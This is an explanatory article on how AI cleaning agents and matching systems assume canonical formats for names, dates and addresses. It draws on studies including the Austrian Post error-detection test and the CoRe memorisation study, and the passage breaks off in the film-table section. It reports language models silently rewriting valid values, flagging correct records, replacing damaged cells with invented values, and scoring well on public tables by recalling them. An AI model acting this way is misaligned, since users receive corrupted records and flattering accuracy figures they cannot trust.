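# Hidden canonical-format assumptions when AI agents clean and reconcile records

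## What it means to clean and match records

Data cleaning means finding and repairing faulty values in a table. Entity resolution, also called matching or record linkage, means deciding which records refer to the same person, place or thing. Governments, hospitals and companies have used computers for both since the 1960s, mostly with hand-written rules and statistical models. Language models now do a growing share of this work. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of works and describes a shift from fixed rules to models that take instructions in plain words, and then to agents that plan and carry out the cleaning. Such an agent is a language model that inspects a table and edits it, either directly or by writing and running code.

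Cleaning and matching both depend on conventions. A convention is a shared rule for writing a kind of value, such as day before month in a date, or family name first in a name. Tables seldom state the conventions behind their values, so anyone who cleans a table has to assume some. Take five records:

| Record | Stored value | Correct if | An error if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name: María José Carreño Quiñones | a person has two family names, one from each parent | the last word is the surname and all the words before it are given names |
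| 2 | Given name: Suparman. Family name: blank | a person may have a single name | everyone must have a family name |
| 3 | Name: Md Rahim Uddin (another list has Mohammed Rahim Uddin) | "Md" is an ordinary way to write Mohammed | names must stand in full, or "Md" means a doctor or the state of Maryland |
| 4 | Date: 03/04/2024, for an event on 3 April | the day comes first | the month comes first, which makes it 4 March |
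| 5 | Address: Rose Cottage, Mill Lane | a house may have a name instead of a number | every address needs a house number |

The first of these names comes from guidance on personal names by W3C, the web standards body. Its bearer would look for herself in a list under Carreño Quiñones in one part of the Spanish-speaking world and under Quiñones in another. Shortening the name to fit a single surname column isn't neutral either. Localize Person Names' *Cultural naming conventions*, the manual of a software library for formatting names, describes the loss of one Spanish surname as "picking a different name".

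Many people in parts of southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only one name. W3C warns that when a form requires a family name, people type "." or "Mr." instead. The requirement itself then creates bad data. An agent that later finds "." in the surname column is right to treat it as junk, but any surname it filled in would be wrong because the person doesn't have one.

As for record 3, many Muslims in Bangladesh write "MD" for Mohammad and read the two as the same name, according to The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Scroope adds in *Bangladeshi Culture* that Muhammad is often a prefix, not the name people use for the man. Software that treats the first word as the given name will therefore file many men under a word that barely distinguishes them.

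### Three things that people call errors

If a clerk types "Carreñp" because the p key is next to the o, the name is wrong under any naming convention. If the clerk types an address correctly but the person moved out two years ago, the value is well formed but false, and only evidence from outside the record can reveal that. The date in record 4 has neither fault, since the clerk typed it as intended and the event did happen on 3 April. It becomes an error only when somebody decides that dates in this table should have the month first or should look like 2024-04-03.

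A system's canonical format is the form it treats as correct and converts other forms into. This conversion is called normalization. Of the three faults, only a departure from the canonical format depends on the cleaner's choice of convention.

Zhou and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of the task, which they call standardization. A function takes a dataset and consistency criteria, and returns a dataset that satisfies them. Turning "7th April 2021" into "20210407" is correct if the criteria call for that format and pointless otherwise. Their list of typical steps also includes changing "SCHOOL" to "school", but the same operation can damage a column of personal names. W3C advises designers never to normalize the casing of such names, because McNamara has a capital in the middle and van der Waals begins with small letters.

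*A Theory for Record Linkage*, the 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter that founded the statistical theory of matching, already drew a version of this distinction. It gave one probability to a name that somebody had misreported and a separate one to a name "differently though correctly reported" in two files. The second was meant for people who changed their names between one file and the next. Two files that follow different naming conventions produce the same effect even when nobody has changed their name.

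Much research on cleaning ignores the distinction because it scores results against a reference table, the "clean" version of a test table. *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a cell as dirty when it differs from the matching cell in the clean table beyond trivial differences such as stray spaces. A typo, a false birth date and a time written as 7:30 where the clean table has 07:30 each count as one dirty cell.

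Format departures can make up a large part of the errors in a table. Wang and colleagues tested HoloClean, an older repair system that picks each correction from a list of candidate values. The candidates included the right answer for 98.8% of the dirty cells in a table of hospital records, but for none in a table of flight times. They attribute the difference mainly to right answers in a normalized form that the candidate lists did not contain.

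### How matching works

Suppose María José Carreño Quiñones appears in a clinic's list and in a library's list, and a program has to find out whether the two records refer to the same person.

The program first normalizes the records, perhaps by putting everything in lower case, stripping the accents, and splitting each name into a given name and a surname. The same name might then yield two reasonable surnames, "carreno" from the clinic's list, where the software keeps the first family name, and "quinones" from the library's list, where the software takes the last word.

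Next the program has to choose which pairs to compare. There are ten billion possible pairs between two lists of 100,000 records each, more than Fellegi and Sunter thought any computer of their day could examine economically. Blocking reduces that number by sorting the records into groups and comparing only records in the same group. Fellegi and Sunter give the example of grouping by Soundex code, which keeps the first letter of a surname and turns later consonants into digits, so that similar-sounding surnames get the same code. "Carreno" becomes C650 and "quinones" becomes Q552, so the program will never compare the two records, even if their birth dates, addresses and telephone numbers agree.

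Fellegi and Sunter treat all pairs outside the blocks as implicit non-links. They showed that blocking lowers the rate of false merges, in which a system treats two people's records as one person's, but raises the rate of missed matches, in which it treats one person's records as different people's. *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching* (Moslemi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) lists blocking among the stages that format differences undermine. It gives the examples of a city that appears as München, Munich and Munique, and of addresses that fill one field in one dataset and several in another.

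Suppose the program forms its groups by year of birth instead, so that the pair survives. It now compares the records field by field and weighs each agreement or disagreement. Two probabilities fix the weight. The first, m, is the chance that a field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the manual for a free matching package from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. The weights are

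- for agreement, log₂(m/u)
- for disagreement, log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

For a surname field with m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, agreement adds log₂(0.95/0.01) = log₂(95), or 6.57, to the match score, and disagreement adds log₂(0.05/0.99), or −4.31. Each point up or down doubles or halves the odds that the records match, so changing the field from agreement to disagreement divides the odds by nearly 1,900.

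In Fellegi and Sunter's formula, m is the product of the probabilities that each source of disagreement is absent. If clerks misreport one name in a hundred in each list, three people in a hundred have names that the two lists report differently but correctly, and no names are missing, then m is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.95. Roughly three in five of the disagreements between true matches would then involve no mistake, but the program would still score each of them at −4.31. The formula also assumes that misreporting is equally likely for every name, and later audits comparing groups of people have tested that assumption.

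Fields differ greatly in what they can prove. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* makes the point with birth dates, which are much stronger evidence of a match than gender. The arithmetic shows why. Two strangers share a gender about half the time, so agreement on it can never earn more than +1. They share an exact birth date about once in 10,000 times, if ages spread evenly over some thirty years. With m at 0.98, agreement on birth date is worth about +13.3 and disagreement about −5.6. If one list writes birth dates day first, the other month first, and the program reads both in the same way, the strongest evidence for a match becomes strong evidence against it. (Dates such as 5 May escape, and so do those with a day above 12, if the program notices that there is no thirteenth month.)

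The program then adds the weights. This is valid only if the fields are independent of one another among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs, which is a simplification. The sum also includes a starting weight for how rare matches are among all pairs. In Splink's worked example, the starting weight is −6.67, or odds of about one in a hundred. Agreement on forename adds 4.74, on surname 6.49 and on email address 8.00, while disagreement on birth date subtracts 1.97 and on city 1.12. The total is 9.48, which gives a probability of about 0.999 that the records match. If the surnames had disagreed, as "carreno" and "quinones" do, their weight would have been −4.31, the total about −1.3 and the probability below 0.3.

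The system declares a match when a pair's score is above a threshold. A match weight of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.99. If the threshold is set at 7, the pair in the example counts as one person with the surname agreement and as two people without it. Raising the threshold prevents false merges but misses more matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds based on the error rates that a user will tolerate, and a pair that scores between them is a "possible link" that a person must resolve.

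### Comparing letters and comparing names

Programs usually score how closely two fields match. For names, the score is usually a string similarity, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the letters two strings share. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) illustrates the limits of this measure with two examples. "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 though they are very probably two people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50 though they may well be the same person. The measure works well for typos, which leave most letters in place. It gives low scores when a nickname, an abbreviation or a different script changes most of the letters, as with "Md" and "Mohammed".

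A language model can do better here because its training text contains many examples of people named Robert being called Bob. Dasanaike argues that such models learn from trillions of words of books, news and web pages what older methods had to learn from labelled examples for each task. His program, EnsembleLink, fetches up to 30 candidates for each record by similarity of meaning and up to 30 more by shared runs of letters. Several scorers, including language models that read both records together, then rank the candidates. EnsembleLink needs no blocking field and links 1,000 records to a list of a million in about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

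More commonly, language models take over only the later part of the older procedure. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which a filter that needs little compute proposes pairs and the language model judges them. A wrongly split surname can still keep a true pair from reaching the model. Chen and colleagues also note that accuracy is unstable when the prompt fails to bring out fine differences between similar entities. The model's knowledge is also only as good as the text it came from. Dasanaike expects extra training to help most where a task depends on context specific to one dataset. A local way of writing names is context of that kind.

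### How a data-cleaning agent works

The simplest way to clean a table with a language model is to show it a few cells at a time and ask for corrections, but this is slow and expensive on a large table. The newer method is to have the model write a program that cleans the table. TabClean, a June 2026 system from Wang and colleagues, works this way.

A person first labels a sample of rows with their correct values. In the experiment's six tables, the samples ranged from 110 to 369 rows. Software then summarizes each column of the sample, recording common and rare values, gaps, and which strings it can read as dates, times or numbers. One language-model agent diagnoses what is wrong, another plans the repairs, and a third writes them as Python code. The system runs the code on the labelled sample, compares the result with the correct values, and sends the failures back for another round. When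 the score is good enough or stops improving, the system runs the best program on the whole table without using a language model.

On a tax table of 200,000 rows, this took under five minutes and cost eight cents. IterClean, a system that prompts a model repeatedly, cost $93.49 on the same table. The two approaches also produce different kinds of mistakes. A model that judges cells one by one may treat the same date differently in different rows, while a program applies one assumption to all 200,000. A person can find that assumption by reading the program, but may not think to look.

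Wang and colleagues require the program to leave ambiguous values unchanged. Each repair has a guard, a condition that a cell must meet before the code may change it. The agents sort possible repairs by the evidence for them, and write code only where the target is mechanically clear or other rows of the table support it. They skip repairs that need outside knowledge, such as those to sparse addresses, or mark them for a person to review.

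That last rule helps only when the program can detect that a value is ambiguous. In TabClean's introductory example, a column of flight times contains 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM, and the clean table uses 07:30. Rewriting 730 as 07:30 assumes a 24-hour clock, since on a 12-hour clock the flight might leave in the evening. Likewise, code that handles only month-first dates will read 03/04/2024 as 4 March without detecting any ambiguity. Such a change is a silent correction if the agent neither asks about it nor reports it.

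Precision, recall and F1 usually summarize how well an agent has done. Suppose the reference table differs from the dirty table in 100 cells, and the agent changes 80 cells, 72 of them to the value in the reference table. Precision is the share of the changes that are right, 72/80 or 0.90. Recall is the share of the dirty cells that the agent repaired, 72/100 or 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72), or 0.80. In matching, false merges lower precision and missed matches lower recall.

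A false flag, in which the agent marks a valid value as an error, should also lower precision, but it does so only if the reference table keeps that value. If the table's creators preferred another convention, rewriting a valid date or name to match it counts as a success.

TabClean reached a precision of 0.99 or 1.00 on all six tables, with recall between 0.68 and 0.98. Only a change to a cell that was already clean counts against precision here, while a wrong repair to a dirty cell counts against recall. The programs therefore almost never spoiled a clean cell, but some of their repairs may still have been wrong. Their caution also hurt TabClean's F1 on the hospital table, which was 0.87, against 0.95 for the two best rivals. Wang and colleagues suggest that the identifiers and address-like fields in that table need outside evidence that the system does not use.

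### Where the convention comes from

The prompt is the most visible source of a canonical format. A user who asks for dates in the form 2024-04-03 specifies how the output should look, but not whether 03/04/2024 should become 2024-04-03 or 2024-03-04, and a wrong choice would make a correct date incorrect. In TabClean, the labelled sample partly fills this gap, because the labeller shows by example how to read the old values as well as how to write the new ones. An instruction to "clean up this table" doesn't specify how to read the old values or how to write the new ones.

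When the prompt doesn't specify which form of a value to use, the model relies on its training. The knowledge that links Bob to Robert also makes some forms of a name, date or address more familiar than others, and the model will probably choose the familiar form when nothing in the table contradicts it. Wang and colleagues evidently recognize this risk, since their evidence rules are meant to keep a model from turning "plausible world knowledge" into edits that the table does not support.

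The third source is the code library, the ready-made software that the agent's program calls. Libraries that read tables often infer each column's type, which can turn a postcode such as 02139 into the number 2139 before cleaning begins. TabClean's programs must therefore read every value as plain text. Date parsers also have their own defaults for the order of day and month.

Libraries for handling names also contain assumptions. According to IBM's *Personal names*, a page of the manual for its name-matching software, many names have no true surname in the Western sense, but databases force them into a surname field anyway. The software therefore splits every name into two fields, given name and surname, and assigns each part based partly on how often it has been used as one or the other. This is a sensible way to make names comparable when the databases already use those fields. But an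 agent that calls the library also applies the two-field rule, even though its own code may never mention surnames.

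## Names, phone numbers and addresses: the Austrian Post test

Without instructions about format, a language model must rely on what it learned in training. In *Detecting and Cleaning Errors in Personal Contact Information with Large Language Models*, Glock, Dominka-Kiss and colleagues (2025), a team that included Austrian Post staff, asked four models to find errors in Austrian contact records, suggest repairs and explain what they had found. The explanations often show which convention a model had assumed.

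Each record had 14 fields: first and last name, email address, date of birth, a telephone number in three parts, and an address that went down to the stairway and door. The researchers joined real addresses from the official Austrian register to invented people. They made batches of 5,000 records and damaged them at seven levels, from 2.5% to 40%, with eight kinds of error:

- a wrong, extra or missing letter, digit or special character, such as "40b0" for a postal code (three kinds)
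- a small first letter where the field requires a capital
- extra information, such as "Salzburg, Altstadt" in the city field
- a contradiction between fields, such as the city Salzburg with the postal code 1220, which belongs to Vienna
- a typo that happens to produce another valid value, such as Lienz for Linz
- a value in the wrong field, such as a surname in the first-name field

Two of these are errors only under a convention. Altstadt is Salzburg's old town, so "Salzburg, Altstadt" is accurate, but the field should hold only the city. A surname that starts with a lowercase letter may also be correct, as in van der Waals. Experts from Austrian Post helped design the errors, so the rules presumably suit its own data.

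A second table, which came from Austrian Post itself, also combined real addresses with invented people. It had errors in seven of the fields.

The researchers gave Llama-3, Llama-4, DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.1 one record at a time, with the same prompt and no training examples. The older tools needed training. The researchers trained Raha, which finds errors, and Baran, which repairs them, on a dirty table and its clean version. They also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce clean records, on 50,000 examples.

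### Finding errors and repairing them

These are F1 scores on the synthetic records for some of the fields, averaged over the levels of damage:

| Field | Finding errors: best language model | Finding errors: Raha | Repairing errors: best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last name | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| First name | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Country | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Street | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
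| City | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Postal code | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Date of birth | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Email | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Phone number | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The best language model beat Raha and the autoencoder at finding errors in every field. But a tool that never scores above 0.06 has hardly worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-tuned older tool would perform. Baran's repairs scored no better, and the autoencoder scored close to zero throughout.

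The language models' main weakness was flagging too many undamaged values. For first names, their average precision was 0.5 and their average recall 0.8. In a column with 100 damaged first names, they would find 80 of them and also flag about 80 that were fine. They did far worse on email, with an F1 of 0.08. Their recall was generally higher than their precision, so their precision on email was probably below 0.08, which would mean that more than nine in ten of the email addresses they flagged were undamaged.

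The models did much better on the company table, where Llama-4 scored 0.97 for streets and 0.88 for cities. This may be partly because errors were common there. Glock and colleagues mention that Raha marked nearly every record as wrong in some fields of this table, and Raha's F1 for cities was 0.57. If City was one of those fields, about 40% of the city values must have been wrong, because flagging every value gives an F1 of 0.57 only at that error rate.

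When a model over-flags, its precision depends heavily on the share of errors in the data. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of valid values. Among 1,000 values with 400 errors, it makes 360 right flags and 60 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.86. With only 20 errors, it makes 18 right flags and 98 wrong ones, and precision falls to 0.16. The F1 scores would be about 0.88 and 0.26, not far from the actual scores for cities on the two tables. This can't be the whole explanation, because Glock and colleagues found that the level of damage made little difference on the synthetic records. They put more weight on the kinds of error in each table. Still, most of such a model's flags on a fairly clean address list are likely to be wrong.

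Repairing errors was usually harder than finding them, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model. If the postcode 1220 appears with Salzburg, either could be wrong, and the street may be the only way to tell which. No model can work out a missing birth date. In such cases the language models sometimes described the correct format and advised further investigation. Baran beat them on birth dates and house numbers in the company table, probably because it filled in a value for every error it detected. Its score for birth dates was only 0.06, but the models scored zero. Guessing can earn a little credit under F1 and leaving a gap earns none, although most people would prefer a gap to an invented date of birth.

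### Where the false flags came from

The models often rejected valid phone numbers as too short. The explanation for rejecting 77712 was that "correct Austrian telephone numbers should have 7-8 digits", but Austria has older, shorter numbers that are legal. The model had treated a typical length as a required one. This mistake had an unusually large effect on the synthetic data because the researchers generated numbers of three to seven digits, and a minimum of seven would rule out all but the longest. A real customer list probably has fewer short numbers, so the score of 0.08 may exaggerate the problem, though any valid short numbers on the list would still be wrongly flagged.

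**Foreign email domains.** The models flagged email addresses without a typical Austrian domain. They treated an unusual combination of country and domain as an error, though plenty of people in Austria have addresses that end in .com or .de. Some of these flags arose from how the researchers built the data. For example, one invented resident of Austria had a French government email domain, which would make a careful clerk suspicious too. The models also flagged mismatched names, such as Kai Eckl with the address jan.beck@ait.at. Glock and colleagues give this mismatch as an example of an error they want to detect, but they never planted contradictions in the email field, so each such flag counted as false. The email score therefore mixes real over-flagging with reasonable suspicions that the answer key didn't cover.

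The country-code field holds Austria's international telephone prefix as a whole number, 43. All four models treated the missing "+" as an error. People do write the prefix as +43 in letters and on business cards, but a numeric field can't store a plus sign. The researchers gave the models the values without the field types, so nothing in the record ruled out +43. Llama-3 presumably made the mistake much less often, since it scored 0.95 in this field while the other three scored between 0.30 and 0.45.

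A real error in one field also led the models to flag correct values in related fields. When a dialling code read "68=6", they marked the country code and phone number as wrong too, because the three together would not make a working number. They also flagged dialling codes that did not match the city, even though mobile numbers aren't tied to a place. Sometimes a model marked a value as wrong because it couldn't check it.

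Small Austrian towns often use the town's name as the street name, and several towns may share one postal code. The models had trouble with both. They had little information about small places and defaulted to the usual pattern, in which a street and its town have different names. A town's name in the street field also looks just like one of the planted errors, a value in the wrong field. The same assumption can help, as in a company table record that had Bregenz as the street, 6900 as the city and Schloßgasse as the postal code. The model correctly put all three back in place. A model can only tell such a mix-up from a village address if it has learned about the village or looks it up.

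The language models were very good at detecting damaged country values, but they often replaced them with "AT" or "Austria". Both denote the same country as "AUT", which was the only valid form in this data. On the company table, no language model scored above 0.37 for repairing the country name field, while Baran, which had learned "AUT" from the clean table it trained on, scored 0.52. (Glock and colleagues discuss this problem under the country code, but the scores belong to the country name field.) Other rows used "AUT", but a model that processes one record at a time has no access to them. Glock and colleagues suggest putting the valid code in the prompt.

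These models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones probably contain more information about Austrian villages and old phone numbers, so they may make fewer mistakes caused by missing information. Better general knowledge would not help with "AUT" or the plus sign, though, because those rules are specific to one organisation's table. A model has to get them from the prompt, the field types or the other rows. Replacing a stored value with a more familiar form can do more damage when the value is a fact about a film or a hospital.

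All the planted errors leave some trace in the record, but the most common fault in real address lists, an out-of-date address, does not. Glock and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the German postal service which found that one in eight customer addresses were wrong, mostly because they were out of date. They conclude that fully automatic cleaning is not feasible yet and want a person to check the model's suggestions.

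### Addresses that do not fit the fields

The Austrian records had addresses already split into fields. Often an address is a single line of text, and software called an address parser has to label its parts first. The labels are designed for addresses with certain parts, which many addresses lack.

Some houses, such as Rose Cottage, have a name instead of the number that a parser is designed to find. Addresses in India and China can run to 200 or 300 words and include directions, mobile numbers and delivery instructions, according to research that Glock and colleagues cite. "Behind the temple, near the old bus stand" may be the most useful part of such an address, but it contains no street name or house number.

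Most streets in Japan have no names, and addresses identify blocks. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government is at 2-8-1 Nishi-Shinjuku, Shinjuku-ku. The 2 identifies a subdivision of the Nishi-Shinjuku district, the 8 a block within it, and the 1 a building on that block. A parser with slots for a street name and a street number might take Nishi-Shinjuku as the street and 2-8-1 as the number. The output would look tidy, but the street column would contain a district. An agent that later checked the column against a street register would find no such street and report an error in a correct address.

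Parsers learn these patterns from examples. Libpostal, a widely used free parser, learned from tens of millions of addresses in OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map. The mapping company Mapzen collaborated on the parser, and its article *Inside Libpostal* notes that every country has its own addressing conventions. Senzing, a software company, trained a newer version on 1.2 billion records from more than 230 countries.

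A test of parsers for bank payments shows how much this exposure matters. *Fighting crime with Transformers* (Hammami, Baligand and Petrovski, 2024) compared libpostal with Deepparse, a neural parser trained on addresses from 20 countries. On neat addresses, Deepparse had an F1 of 0.992 for countries in its training data and 0.727 for other countries. Libpostal, whose training data covered all these countries, scored 0.992 on the same addresses from those other countries, so the addresses themselves were not harder.

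Word order seems to be part of the problem. The researchers rearranged the addresses to match the order used in real payment messages, and sometimes dropped parts of them. Deepparse's score fell to 0.826 on familiar countries but rose slightly, to 0.767, on unfamiliar ones. It had apparently learned the usual address order for the familiar countries, and lost that advantage when the order changed.

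Both parsers do well on clean addresses partly because of how "clean" is defined. In Deepparse's data, a clean address has, among other things, a street name, a municipality and a province, and an address missing any of these is "incomplete". A house in a village without street names therefore has an incomplete address, even if its mail always arrives. Hammami and colleagues drew their test addresses only from the clean group, and left out any that were not in the Latin alphabet because payment messages use Latin letters.

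Real messages were much harder. On 1,600 payment messages the researchers labelled by hand, libpostal scored 0.675 and the best model, which they trained on artificially messy addresses, scored 0.801. People had left out parts of the address, misspelled them or put them in an odd order, and some had added phone numbers or a note such as "Address information is in line 4".

The researchers introduced the label "out of address" for such additions. It suits an account number, but when they translated libpostal's labels into their own, they also put "near", "staircase", "entrance" and "island" under it. Austrian Post gives the stairway its own field, because a large apartment building in Vienna may have several. In the training data, the label also covers post-box numbers, which in some countries are the normal way to receive mail, and repeated words. In the researchers' example, "germany germany",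 the second "germany" is surplus. But in a small Austrian town where the street and the town share a name, both copies belong to the address, and the model has to learn to distinguish the two cases.

Hammami and colleagues also tried small language models from 2023. On messy addresses from unfamiliar countries, Llama 2 scored 0.47 and Mistral 0.61, well below the 0.92 of the best specialised model. Those scores are now out of date, but one mistake still matters. Some outputs contained a country that was not in the message, because the model had inferred it from the city. The inference is usually right, but a payment to someone in Vienna, Virginia, could be assigned to Austria. Banks parse addresses largely to establish the country for regulators, so an inferred country that looks like a stored one could cause errors in the regulatory check.

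### Banks move to structured addresses

Banks around the world now face this conversion at scale. Swift runs the network through which banks send one another payment messages, and more than 98% of payment instructions on it now use ISO 20022, an international message standard. The standard allows addresses as free text, but the banks decided in 2023 to phase that out. Two formats will remain, as Swift's *Unstructured address data is being removed. Are you ready?* explains:

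- In a fully structured address, every part has its own field. The street might be Mark Lane, the building number 55, the building name The Corn Exchange, the floor 6, the postcode EC3R 7NE, the town London and the country GB.
- In a hybrid address, only the town and the country need their own fields. The rest can stay in up to two lines of free text, with at most 70 characters each.

The example also shows that a canonical format can be specific to one system. Swift uses two-letter country codes such as GB, so the code for an Austrian customer would be AT. In Austrian Post's data, changing the country to AT counted as a mistake.

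The hybrid format has a clear advantage for unusual addresses because the bank has to identify only the town and country, and it keeps the other words as the customer wrote them. Nobody has to decide whether Nishi-Shinjuku is a street, or which field should hold "near the old bus stand". However, the 140-character limit is still too short for the longest Indian addresses, and a rural address may not contain an obvious town.

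Banks can convert old addresses by machine with Libpostal or Deepparse, which are free, or with similar services that companies sell. Uniserv's *Data Model*, the documentation for one of these services, warns that the result "may vary over time and by country". Swift gives banks data on how the addresses in their messages are structured so that they can track their progress.

Few published accuracy figures are broken down by country. GRAAL-Research, the group behind Deepparse, gives separate figures for the 20 countries it trained the parser on. The parser should do best in those countries, and Hammami and colleagues' results suggest that a bank elsewhere can't assume the same accuracy. Hammami and colleagues don't break down their figures for real payment messages by country. A bank could label a few hundred of its own addresses from each country and test a tool on them before converting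 the rest, much as Hammami and colleagues did with their 1,600 messages.

Swift favours asking the customer. Its page *ISO 20022*, which predates the postponement of the deadline, argues that address information "must be sourced at origin" and that Swift therefore can't offer a fallback for banks that aren't ready. Companies have to collect the town and country of each person they pay and send both to the bank with the payment. This takes longer than running a parser, but the person who lives at an address is the best authority on its parts.

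The original deadline was 14 November 2026. On 27 August, Swift (2026) postponed it because large parts of the industry, in all regions, could not meet it. Swift promised an update by December, but its guidance page still gave no new date on 1 December. The Bank of England also deferred the matching changes to its own payment system on 27 August (*Delay to the November 2026 RTGS standards release*, 2026). The Bank expects a 12-month delay, to November 2027, but this still needs confirmation (*ISO 20022* page).

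Unstructured addresses are becoming less common. In April 2026, Swift found them for 61.2% of payers and 62.9% of payees. By October the shares were 46.5% and 49.6%. Swift cautions that these figures don't measure how complete the addresses are beyond the mandatory fields. They also don't measure whether a parser chose the right town.

The remaining work will also fall unevenly. Before the postponement, about 65 payment systems had no plans to adopt the new formats in time, and Swift expected the resulting problems to affect smaller banks and emerging markets most. Some of those markets also have the addresses that parsers handle worst, and audits of address matching have found that results differ between populations. Banks there could use the extra time to ask customers how their addresses should be divided.

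## Film and hospital tables: when a model replaces a stored value with a familiar one

When a model changes a film's director or a hospital's city, it replaces one fact with another, whereas changing "AUT" to "Austria" only breaks a list's format. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) measured how often models replace facts this way, and how much the models' cleaning skill depends on already knowing the hospitals and films in the table. They call their method CoRe. The paper came out in November 2026, ahead of its 2027 journal volume.

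Researchers usually test cleaning tools on a few public tables about real hospitals, films and beers. Suppose a model repairs the damaged city name "Shxffixld" to "Sheffield". It may have used the rest of the table, the usual spelling of English words, facts it learned about that hospital, or a copy of the test table in its training data. The repair gets the same score in all four cases, but only the first two sources would help with a private list of suppliers that nobody has written about.

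### Four versions of each table

CoRe compares four versions of a 1,000-row table:

- The original is the public table with its usual errors.
- The fresh version contains real records from outside the public table, with errors of the same kinds. The hospital records come from the July 2026 edition of a US government register. The films are others from IMDb, the film database, with similar release years and numbers of votes.
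- The word-based version has the same rows as the original, but with invented names made from English words, and random digits in place of postcodes, phone numbers and other identifying numbers.
- The syllable-based version has meaningless names instead, such as "Drikel Jouiou" for a film. General words such as "hospital" and "street" stay as they are.

The errors are in the same places in the original and both renamed versions. If an x replaces both e's in Sheffield, it also replaces the letters at the same positions in the invented town's name. Values that don't identify anything, such as film years and hospital quality measures, also stay the same. All three versions therefore contain almost the same damage, so a lower score on one is unlikely to come from a harder mix of errors.

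But renaming changes more than familiarity. It also removes some clues within the row, because a random postcode doesn't fit its state as a real one does. The fresh tables are a looser comparison because they have their own errors. The fresh hospital data also doesn't test unfamiliar places, since 33 of its 34 hospitals appear in the original.

Yang and colleagues tested four commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol) and four smaller, older ones that anyone can download. In the main test, the models received 20 rows at a time, each about a different hospital or film, so they couldn't copy a missing value from another row about the same one. The prompt contained no examples. It asked for a list of corrections and told the models to leave correct cells alone.

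### Damaged hospital names

Nearly every error in the hospital table is a character that has turned into an x, which makes the damage easy to see. Of the 509 errors, 219 are in the columns that name or locate a hospital. These are the F1 scores for those columns:

| Model | Repairing: original | Repairing: fresh | Repairing: English words | Repairing: syllables | Finding errors: syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
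| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair score fell from 0.88 with the real names to 0.50 with names made of English words and 0.16 with names made of meaningless syllables. The first drop is probably mostly because the model could no longer use what it had learned about real hospitals. The second is because it could no longer use English spelling, which is enough to restore the missing letter in "Stxne" but doesn't help with a meaningless word. In the columns that don't identify a hospital, the model's score stayed between 0.91 and 0.95 in all four versions, so the invented names didn't make it worse at cleaning in general.

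Some of the loss in the syllable table was unavoidable, because 97 of the 219 damaged values are numbers, and nothing in the 20 rows can restore a missing digit in a random phone number. A model that repaired every damaged word and left every number alone would score about 0.72. With the real hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.88, which required at least 170 correct repairs, so it must have restored about 50 damaged numbers. It could have worked out some from the city or state, but it probably recalled most of them.

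GPT-6.1-Sol's score fell only to 0.62, partly because of how Yang and colleagues had built the names. They made all the syllable names from the same 24 syllables, and every batch of 20 rows contained all 24. For 95 of the damaged names, only one combination of those syllables fits the remaining letters. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of these 95 names, while the other commercial models restored between 8 and 12. Nobody had given it the list of syllables, so it seems to have picked up the pattern from the surrounding names. It repaired only 6 of the 97 numbers, which follow no such pattern. The result for names is encouraging for tables with local conventions, because the model used a pattern found only in the table.

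The other three commercial models found far more errors than they could repair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 28 correct repairs in the syllable table, and its F1 of 0.16 implies about 130 changes, nearly all of them to damaged cells. This means it replaced roughly 100 damaged names and numbers with other wrong values. GPT-6.1-Sol made 105 changes, of which 100 were correct. It scored lower for finding errors because it left alone most of the values it couldn't restore. That would be better for most users, since a visible x warns the next reader that something is missing.

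Larger models were better mainly at repairing familiar names. For Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the repair scores on the original hospital table were 0.22, 0.44 and 0.55. With syllable names, the scores were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03. Someone who chose the 32-billion-parameter model because of its score on the public table would gain almost nothing on a table of unfamiliar names.

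More evidence from the table can make up for much of the lost familiarity. When Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 labelled rows and the positions of the errors, its score with syllable names rose from 0.16 to 0.75. TabClean, which writes a cleaning program for the whole table, scored at least 0.96 on all four versions. The full hospital table has many rows about each hospital, so a value with an x in one row often appears undamaged in another. The worst results therefore apply to a model that works through a table in small batches without labelled examples.

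### Film years and the middle candidate

The film table combines records from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. The reference table generally follows IMDb, but 190 rows of the dirty table have values in the style of Rotten Tomatoes. Many of these aren't errors in the ordinary sense. For example, the two sites may credit different writers, and both lists may be legitimate. Likewise, 105 running times are in hours and minutes. Converting them to minutes gives the reference value in 50 cases and a different number in the other 55.

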